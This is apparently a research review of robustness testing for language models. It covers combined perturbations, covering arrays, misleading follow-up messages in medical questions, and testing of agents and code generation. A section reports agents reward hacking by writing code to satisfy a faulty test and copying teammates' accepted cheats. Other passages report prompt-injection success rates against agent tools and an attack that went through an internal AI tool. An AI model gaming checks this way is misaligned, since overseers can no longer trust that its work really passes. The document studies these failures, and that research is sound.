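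When the perturbations were combined, six of the eight models lost between 10 and 27 points more than the sum of their losses from each perturbation alone. Llama could not have lost more than the sum, because that sum was twice its original score. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost less than the sum and still scored 78 percent, so most of the altered questions must have remained answerable.

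The other models' final scores are oddly low. GPT-4 finished at 15 percent and Mistral Small at 4 percent, while guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. The models may have avoided "None of the above" or answered in a form that the scoring program rejected. If so, part of the interaction could reflect how they handled the answer format rather than how well they understood the questions.

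A chain of edits written by a language model, including translation and shortening, lowered scores by 28.8 points on average. The paper describes one step in the chain as rewording the question in one place and as reversing its logic in another. The steps' separate losses add up to 31.1 points if that step is rewording and far more if it is reversal. The combined loss is smaller than the sum in both cases, so the interaction is negative. Reversing a question's logic also changes its correct answer, so it isn't a perturbation in the sense of an answer-preserving edit.

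### Second-language English with typos

Typos and non-native grammar often occur together in ordinary use, though many of these edits are unlikely to. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in the simplified English of beginners with eight first languages. They then added typos at three rates and tested four models on six benchmarks. The table shows the points lost on MMLU at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight languages.

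| Model | Beginner's English | Typos | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 20.7 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 27.0 |

Applying both changes always lowered accuracy more than either change alone, but for the first three models the drop was slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. The paper's text states a negative interaction of 10.8 points for ChatGPT-5.2 on this benchmark, but the accuracies it reports imply only half a point.

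Llama's negative interaction of nearly 13 points may not be real either, because its score on the unaltered questions may be wrong. That score, 69.2 percent, is identical to Qwen's, and Llama loses 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate, where no other model loses more than 2. If the true score were 60 percent, the interaction would shrink to less than 4 points. All three losses are measured from this score, so any error in it changes the interaction by the same number of points.

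On school maths, the average interaction between the two perturbations was close to zero. Results varied more when the models had to write longer answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, applying both perturbations together lowered DeepSeek's score by 6.3 points more than the sum of their separate effects, but lowered ChatGPT's by 8.4 points less than the sum. On AlpacaFarm, where another model compares each answer with a reference, the combined drop was slightly larger than the sum for all four models, and ChatGPT had the largest excess at 5.1 points.

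The rewriting may also have removed information. It lowered ChatGPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points, while paraphrasing in Brittlebench barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. The models and benchmarks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the rewriting made some questions harder for anyone to understand.

### Failures that the averages hide

Researchers testing image classifiers faced the problem of combined changes earlier. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C sort image damage by type and severity and apply one type at a time. Arif and colleagues point out that a system that finds lane markings in either fog or motion blur alone may still miss them when both are present. A benchmark designer can add a few such mixtures by hand but can't anticipate them all.

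Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, went further and tested every pair of image and text perturbations in a fixed library. They ran four models, with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions about images. They applied five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typos, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 20 altered images and 20 altered texts, which made 400 pairs.

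The average scores show no interaction between image and text changes. Qwen3-VL scored 75.60 percent on the unaltered inputs and averaged 74.28 percent across the single changes, half to images and half to texts. Adding the average image and text losses predicts 72.96 percent for the pairs, exactly the score it got. Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.28 percent on the pairs, against a prediction of 67.29.

Yet Qwen3-VL failed at least one pair of changes on 25.8 percent of the questions that it answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share was 28.7 percent. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the pair tests on these questions failed, so the failures barely moved the average. On other questions, the effects of the two changes must have overlapped enough to offset these failures.

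Each question has 400 chances to fail, so a smaller library would have found failures on fewer questions. Random errors don't explain the result. When Wan and Wang reran the failed pairs, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of the matched passing tests failed. They also reviewed 71 of the failures and confirmed that 57 were genuine. Two annotators checked 300 questions and found that the text edits had preserved the meaning in all of them.

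Testing only the strongest perturbations missed some failures. Among the questions that also passed the 25 strongest pairs, 11.4 percent failed a milder pair with Qwen3-VL and 14.1 percent with Qwen2.5-VL. Typos are placed anew at each severity level, so a mild version may change a word that the severe version leaves intact.

*MedDialBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated medical consultations, where pairs of difficult patient behaviours did more harm than predicted only when the patient invented symptoms or facts. Under the other pairs, which closely matched the prediction, the model still failed on 11 to 16 percent of the cases it had diagnosed correctly under each behaviour alone. Invented facts are a weaker test of robustness because they change the evidence a doctor must rely on.

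### Which part of the prompt matters

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a weak spot in the same way. The tools built by Xiao and colleagues treat the prompt and the text as one string, so their success rates don't show which part was fragile. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into five components: the directive that states the task, additional information, the output format, examples, and a role such as "You are a medical expert". Zheng, Li and colleagues tested their method, ComPerturb, which alters one component at a time, on five models and four tasks. This table gives the average success rate for two of ComPerturb's five kinds of edit, before the filtering described below.

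| Component altered | Synonyms | Whole component deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Role | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Control (no meaningful component) | 54.7% | 61.4% |

With synonyms, the average failure rate over the five components is 54.7 percent, the same as for the control. A tester who looked only at that average would conclude that synonyms had no effect, although they raised the failure rate by 5 points in the directive, the only component that clearly differed from the control. The paper describes the control rates as the lowest, but the rates for the role, format and example are lower.

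The high control rates also suggest that many answers were wrong for reasons unrelated to the edited component. Deleting the directive is not a fair robustness test, since a model can't be expected to perform a task it hasn't been given. Zheng and colleagues also report results for only the 20 percent of altered prompts whose perplexity rose most. This filter favours the least natural text, and it raised the control rates along with the other rates.

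ComPerturb never changes two components together, so it can't measure how they interact. Rewording the directive might do little harm when the examples still show what the task is, but much more harm when the examples are damaged too. Testing this would require running four versions of each prompt (neither change, each alone, and both) on the same questions.

### How far the results extend

The evidence is too varied to show that perturbations generally amplify each other. Large positive interactions appear in the AutoEvoEval chain and probably in Brittlebench, but most results for beginner's English on closed questions are near zero or negative. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), which stacks misleading interventions in medical conversations, likewise reports that 85 percent of its combinations did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

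The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Brittlebench tests pairs of perturbations on only one model and one benchmark, and most of the other text experiments use short multiple-choice questions. Few experiments combine more than two perturbations, and none of the models dates from late 2026. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but accuracy has a floor near chance, so a serious combined failure can show up as a small or negative interaction. These experiments may therefore understate the combined effect of perturbations on tasks with free-form answers.

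A model that answers a question correctly under each of two perturbations alone may still fail when they are combined, even if their average effects add up exactly. Testers therefore have to run some combinations, and the practical problem is choosing which ones.

### Covering arrays

Pairwise testing is one answer to that problem. It is the simplest form of combinatorial testing, which can also cover every combination of three or more settings. A set of tests with such coverage is called a covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight full combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

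| Test | Processor | Protocol | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intel | IPv6 | Linux |
| B | AMD | IPv4 | Linux |
| C | Intel | IPv4 | Windows |
| D | AMD | IPv6 | Windows |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in some row. A program that crashes whenever Linux runs on an AMD processor will fail test B. But the tests will miss a crash that occurs only with Windows, AMD and IPv4 together, because no row contains all three. The same array would work for a prompt with three optional changes, such as typos, a reworded instruction and shuffled options.

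The method works well on ordinary software because most faults involve few settings. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, about 40 percent of the failures required only a single value, such as a file name that was too long. Another 30 percent required a pair of values, and almost 90 percent in total required three or fewer. The US standards agency NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that required more than six factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* that if no fault needs more than n settings, testing every combination of n settings is as good as testing everything. This holds for settings with few distinct values.

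Testers have begun to use combinatorial interaction testing on LLMs, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). *STELLAR* compares its own search with an approach based on combinations of four features. None of these studies establishes that LLM failures involve few factors.

The rule may not carry over unchanged to language models. A crash caused by Linux on an AMD processor will usually happen whatever file the user opens. A language model may fail on one question with typos and shuffled options but answer the next correctly with the same pair, so a single row of the array is a weak test unless the tester runs it on many questions. Unlike "Linux", "typos" also covers many possible settings, because the typos can fall on different words, so an array can include typos and still miss the particular one that causes a failure.

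Arif and colleagues provide the closest thing to supporting evidence. They ran tests with one or two perturbations on four image tasks and one language task, then trained a small statistical model on the results to predict robustness under three or four. The error in aggregate robustness was below 7 percent, and the method required 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs. This suggests that average robustness under higher-order combinations can largely be predicted from tests with fewer perturbations. But the M3-Test results show that an average can be predictable even when a quarter of the apparently safe questions fail, and one language task is little evidence for a general rule about LLMs.

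A direct test would be practical. Five perturbations, each on or off, give 32 versions of a question, so 500 questions would take 16,000 queries. For every failure, the tester could find the smallest set of perturbations that causes it, and count how many failures need one perturbation, how many need two, and so on. Repeating the failed queries would remove most of the random errors.

Wan and Wang compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing 25 pairs per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found. A question counts as vulnerable if it passed every test of a single perturbation but failed at least one pair in the full library.

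| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest damage first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Order learned from other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The arrays had four factors, the type and strength of the image damage and the type and strength of the text damage, and covered every pair of values across them. Pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee finding a failure that needs a particular blur at one strength and a particular typo setting at another, because that failure involves all four factors. The arrays did better than random choice but worse than testing the strongest damage first.

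The best order started with the combinations that had most often broken other models. Zhang and colleagues found that added text affected different questions in different models, but here the damaging combinations were similar enough across models for this order to help. The drawback is that collecting the earlier results from the other models takes between 327,000 and 420,000 queries. Once those results are available, testing 300 questions on a new model takes about 10,000 to 13,000 queries.

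## Evidence from multi-turn, retrieval and agent systems

Nearly every experiment so far sends the model one input and checks one answer, but deployed systems often take several inputs and act in several steps. For example, an assistant that answers email for an online shop might read the customer's message, look up the order, retrieve the refund policy, issue a refund and write a reply. A tool like TextFooler would change words in the customer's message and check the reply. It would not test the other entry points: the order database, the policy document, earlier messages and any notes the assistant has saved.

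Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. If the customer swaps two digits in the order number, the database may return someone else's order, and the assistant may refund the wrong amount in a fluent email. If the database finds no such order, the assistant may instead ask the customer to check the number. Testing the model alone can't show which will happen. Because the assistant keeps the conversation in memory, an error in the second message can still affect the answer to the tenth.

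### How failures add up over many steps

Suppose a system takes 50 steps to finish a task, each step fails 1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. The share of runs with at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent.

To keep that share below 5 percent, each step could fail only about once in 1,000 times. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,900 tests without a failure, roughly ten times as many as confirming a rate of 1 percent.

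Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives the general formula for a chain of agents, which are models that act on their own and pass on their results:

V_d = 1 − (1 − V)^d,

where V is the chance that one agent returns a wrong result and d is the number of agents. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all agents have the same error rate, and that no agent corrects an earlier mistake.

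The steps probably don't fail independently, because they often use the same model, or models with similar training, and so share weaknesses. In the extreme case, every step fails on the same 1 percent of tasks, and only 1 percent of runs fail. Later steps can also correct errors. If they correct half of them, the share of failed runs drops from 39 to 22 percent.

If every step after the first failure also goes wrong, the share of runs with a failure is still 39 percent, because errors spread only once a step has failed. But the average number of faulty steps per run rises from 0.5 to about 11. A tester who counts only failed runs could not tell a system that makes isolated errors from one that never recovers from its first error.

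A system can also be more robust than its individual steps. If the shop's assistant runs each message through a spelling corrector that turns the misspelt and correct versions into the same text, the misspelling can't affect the later steps. Maloyan proves more generally that, in a system without randomness, adding a later step can't make the system less robust to changes at its input than the first step alone. The proof doesn't cover models that choose words at random or steps that feed results back to earlier ones. A corrector for customer messages also doesn't fix a badly formatted policy document.

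### What retrieval adds

Many applications search a collection of documents and give the results to the model along with the user's question, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A change to the question can then affect the answer directly, or indirectly by changing which documents the search returns. Maloyan derives a limit on the total effect:

K_system ≤ K_documents × K_retriever + K_question.

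Each K is the most an output can change per unit of change in an input. K_retriever applies to the documents when the question changes, K_documents to the answer when the documents change, and K_question to the answer when only the question changes. If these are 3, 2 and 1, the limit for the whole system is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. A test that rewords the question but keeps the documents fixed could detect only the K_question part, a change of up to 1.

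In practice, nobody can calculate these constants exactly for a neural network. Maloyan suggests estimating them from pairs of similar questions, but the largest movement in a sample may be well below the largest possible movement.

The distance between two sets of documents is also hard to define. If a typo causes a retriever to replace one of five documents, the old and new sets share four of six distinct documents, so the Jaccard distance between them is one-third. But the distance is the same whether the lost document was irrelevant or contained the answer.

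Maloyan's thesis reports a test of agents on MCPBench, a set of 847 scenarios for measuring how often malicious text can take control of an agent's tools. The attacks succeeded 53.7 percent of the time on average, and 12.4 percent with the thesis's defences in place. These are success rates for deliberate attacks, so they can't be used as the error rate per step in the formula for chains. The thesis doesn't measure the limits of perturbation-based testing on a working retrieval pipeline or chain of agents.

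### Follow-up messages in medical conversations

Some of the largest losses in any of these experiments come from conversations in which a model first answers a question and then receives a follow-up message. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* tests five models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, with three kinds of follow-up:

- a neutral request to check the answer;
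- a wrong suggestion, such as a senior clinician's opinion that the answer is C;
- a passage of added context that makes the correct answer look doubtful or another diagnosis look likely.

For comparison, the study also puts wrong suggestions into the original question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows results for a misleading passage that the user presents as relevant information they have found, which was the most harmful type of context for four of the five models.

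| Model | Question alone | Wrong suggestion in question | Neutral follow-up | Wrong suggestion in follow-up | Added context, average | "Found" passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
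| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 24.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 2 points when the question contained a wrong suggestion, but by 43 points when the wrong suggestion came in a follow-up message and by 78 when the follow-up contained the "found" passage. A tester who used only the single-message version would have concluded that the model was hard to mislead.

Those figures don't show how much of the harm comes from the extra turn. The wrong suggestions are worded differently in the two settings, and the single-message tests don't include the misleading passages. A fair comparison would put the same passage in the first message for half of the questions and in a follow-up for the other half. Four of the five models lost less than a point after neutral follow-ups, which suggests that a second turn does little harm by itself. Claude lost almost 7 points, mostly when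 the follow-up asked it to remove assumptions or double-check its answer.

The study does isolate the effect of framing, because it used the same generator for the "found" passages and for passages that the user introduced only as "additional context to consider". Claude answered 13.5 percent of questions correctly with the first framing and 29.9 percent with the second. The framing hardly mattered for GPT-4.1, which scored 47.8 and 49.0 percent. Neither condition involved a document search, so the results show how models treat text that a user claims to have found. A real retrieval system might present its documents differently.

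Two other types of context did less harm on average, perhaps because neither supported a particular wrong option. One argued for a diagnosis that was not among the options, and the other pointed out information missing from the case.

The opening instructions also affected the results. The general-purpose models normally received a short prompt with instructions to put truth first and avoid the doctors' blind spots. Without it, Claude's accuracy after the senior clinician's suggestion fell from 54.0 to 31.0 percent, and GPT-4.1's accuracy after the "additional context" fell from 49.0 to 33.6 percent. But when the context pointed out missing information, GPT-4.1 did better without the prompt, scoring 85.1 percent instead of 72.4 percent. A result for one follow-up message may therefore not hold if the opening instructions change.

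Misleading passages are also perturbations only in a loose sense. GPT-4.1 wrote them to support the most plausible wrong option, with instructions to stay medically accurate and not to contradict the correct answer. The exam's answer should therefore still be correct, but such a passage might give a careful doctor good reason to reconsider. The test measures how well a model weighs new evidence, which a search over synonyms or typos would not measure.

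### Longer context in a follow-up

The study also varied the length of the added context, using 1, 10 and 20 sentences. For GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, longer misleading passages did more harm, while the length of the other two types made almost no difference. For Claude Sonnet 4, lengthening the misleading passages did less and less additional harm, and accuracy recovered as the other two types got longer, especially those about missing information.

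In one example, a man with bladder cancer loses his hearing after chemotherapy, and the task is to identify how the drug caused this. GPT-4.1 chose the correct mechanism after 1 and 10 sentences about a different drug, but the wrong one after 20. In another example, Claude gave a wrong answer about asthma after one sentence on missing test results. After 10 sentences, it gave the correct answer, with the explanation that the missing tests didn't change the underlying immunology.

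These longer passages also contain more arguments for the wrong answer, unlike the pseudo-words and Shakespeare extracts used to test length on single questions. Padding a single misleading sentence with irrelevant text would separate the effect of length from the effect of added arguments. Until someone runs that test, the differences between models are a reason not to extrapolate from one length to another.

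### When agents see each other's work

In a team of agents, one agent's output can become part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when that output contains reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

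Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file containing the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Tests of single agents can greatly understate the risk of cheating in a team, as a rough calculation shows. If 16 agents each had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, about one would cheat on average. But if the other 15 saw that agent's cheating marked as accepted, and 94 percent of them did the same, about 14 more would cheat in the next round.

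A single-agent test could still reveal this weakness if it included the right text. Vaid did something close to this in most of the later experiments, planting a record that contained a cheat and changing one feature at a time. But it is hard to know in advance what text the rest of the system will produce. A tool that perturbs only the original task description would never generate a record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

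Some of the cheating had a simpler cause. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. An ordinary prompt perturbation test could have found this effect, because adding or removing one sentence was enough to reveal it.

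Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated, even though nearly all of the cheats were labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the code itself also shows them a method that passes the test.

After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first file had also been empty. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39 percent against 32. A test that starts a fresh conversation for every problem would miss most of this effect.

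Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This gap could reflect some other difference between the groups, but the team experiments changed only the shared record, and they support the conclusion that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

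Warnings from honest agents could also limit the cheating. With them, the share of agents cheating in the networks was only 12 percent after three rounds. In the smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The behaviour can spread widely in one task and not appear in another, so a fixed error rate per step can't describe it.

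The results also depend on the model. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study therefore can't show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.

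### Incidents in real systems

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among agents that shared a message board. It is unclear how strongly it spread. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

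The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how an attack can proceed in steps through both people and AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September, another engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two colleagues' systems.

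In a statement quoted by ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Binance said the incident was "not a single isolated breach". The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the company has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls. The case shows that attackers do combine entry points in this way. These accounts don't explain what the weakness in the AI tool was or how Binance had tested for it, so we can't tell whether a perturbation test would have missed it.

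### Code generation

Generated code is easier to check than translations or medical advice, because testers can run it.

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) tested six small models on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used edits from two existing toolkits to change characters, words and whole sentences in the task descriptions, and concluded that word changes generally did the most harm and sentence changes the least.

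That ranking is less reliable than it appears. For one version of the CodeGen model on HumanEval, the typical drop in problems solved was 24 percent for word changes, 12 percent for character changes and 5 percent for sentence changes. But the word figure combines results with different original scores. The model solved 21 percent of the problems after PWWS and 23 percent after plain synonym replacement, yet the reported drops are 49 and 7 percent, which imply original scores of about 41 and 25 percent. On MBPP, character changes affected the same model more than word changes did, with typical drops of 34 and 0.3 percent.

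The edits can also change the meaning of a task. In one case, translating a description into German and back turned "rolling maximum" into "rotating maximum elements". The description still included a worked example with the correct output, so a model could work out the intended task from that. Intact examples may partly explain why sentence changes did so little harm.

The study's threat model is much broader than these edits. It describes an insider, or an attacker who has broken into a server, who can insert misleading comments or distort the logic of a request. The comment Liu and colleagues inserted in their test was only "This is a randomly inserted comment". Low losses from such a harmless comment wouldn't show that a model can resist a misleading one. The study concluded that even comments like this caused trouble, which suggests that the broader threat should be tested separately.

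Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, ask a more precise question: how small a change in wording is enough to change what the program does? Their method has four steps:

1. Replace one or more words in the task description with words that are close in meaning, according to a set of word vectors.
2. Sort the new descriptions by their distance from the original.
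3. Have the model write a program for each, starting with the closest, and run it on test data alongside the program from the original description.
4. Stop at the first program that behaves differently, and record the distance to that description and to the last one that passed.

The distances of the last success and the first failure, averaged over many tasks, measure the model's robustness. Both distances are useful because there may be no valid wording between them. If descriptions exist only at distances of 0.1 and 0.4, and the model succeeds at 0.1 but fails at 0.4, a tester can't tell what would happen at 0.2.

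Paul and colleagues found lower robustness on tasks with more complex solutions and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where several parts of a program run at once. This is some of the most direct evidence that complexity affects robustness, but it concerns the complexity of the task, while the RITFIS claim is about the system under test. The four models tested were also old, including Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0.

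A human programmer wouldn't understand some of the rewordings either. One describes a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character", where the original meant a text character, such as a letter. Paul and colleagues keep such mistakes because real users choose wrong words too, but a model can't be expected to recover every lost meaning. Their rule also compares each program with the first one, not with a correct solution, so it records a failure if the first program was wrong and a new wording leads to a correct one.

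Each of these experiments asks for a short program from a single description. A coding agent may read a whole repository, run the tests and revise its work many times. Running the tests gives it a chance to fix a mistake caused by a typo, but it can also end up trying to satisfy a faulty test, as Vaid's agents did.

### Searching over features instead of words

Testing every kind of request an application might receive quickly becomes impossible. Eight request features with five values each give about 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. *STELLAR*, developed by researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, deals with this by searching over features of a request instead of its individual words.

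STELLAR's main example is an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit. A request has content features, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating; style features, such as politeness and slang; and perturbation features, such as missing words, fillers like "hm" and words that sound alike. The 13 features have 11.7 million combinations. STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations, and a language model turns each into a request of up to 12 words. A genetic algorithm then evolves the combinations for three hours, favouring those with the worst results.

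This design makes part of the oracle easier. The tool chose the features of the request, such as an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4, so it can compare them with the venue the assistant returns. Another language model judges whether the wording of the reply is relevant and direct and offers a useful next step. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the comparison methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. The comparisons included random choice and tests designed to cover combinations of four features. In BMW's own system, which retrieves venues from live online services, some failures involved more than the model's answer:

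- A perturbed request led the system to detect the wrong language and reply in German.
- The assistant showed the driver technical instructions about search filters.
- The connection to the application failed, or the reply was empty.

A BMW testing expert said that earlier tests had missed both the technical output and a failure in which the system misread a place name after a perturbation. Such failures depend on how the model, the search service and the surrounding software work together, so a test of the model alone could easily miss them. Some of the connection failures may have been temporary faults unrelated to the request, and repeating the tests would show whether they were.

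The oracle is still imperfect. The judge scored 0.71 on F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Two experts found that about 6.5 percent of 50 sample requests were invalid. GPT-5-Chat had the lowest failure rate in the navigation tests, at 24 percent. If invalid requests were equally common there and all counted as failures, they would account for about a quarter of that rate. The search may also favour requests that the judge scores wrongly, since those look like good results.

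Unlike TextFooler, STELLAR changes content, style and perturbations together, so a failure doesn't show that the perturbation caused it. For example, a request with slang, a missing word and an unusual cuisine may fail because the database has few restaurants of that kind. To find the cause, a tester would have to remove one feature at a time and rerun the request.

A search for the worst results can also concentrate on a few types of failure. In the safety tests on Mistral 7B, random choice covered 92 percent of the groups of similar failures, while STELLAR covered 82 percent. On GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to break, STELLAR covered 98 percent and random choice 96 percent. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* describes a later version that also rewards variety. Across five applications and eight language models, this version found failures at about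 the same rate as the ordinary search, and the failures were generally more varied.

Both versions of STELLAR test only single requests and leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The navigation requests are limited to 12 words, which is shorter than the average film review in MR. STELLAR is a practical way to test complex applications, but it doesn't yet address long inputs or errors that build up over a conversation.
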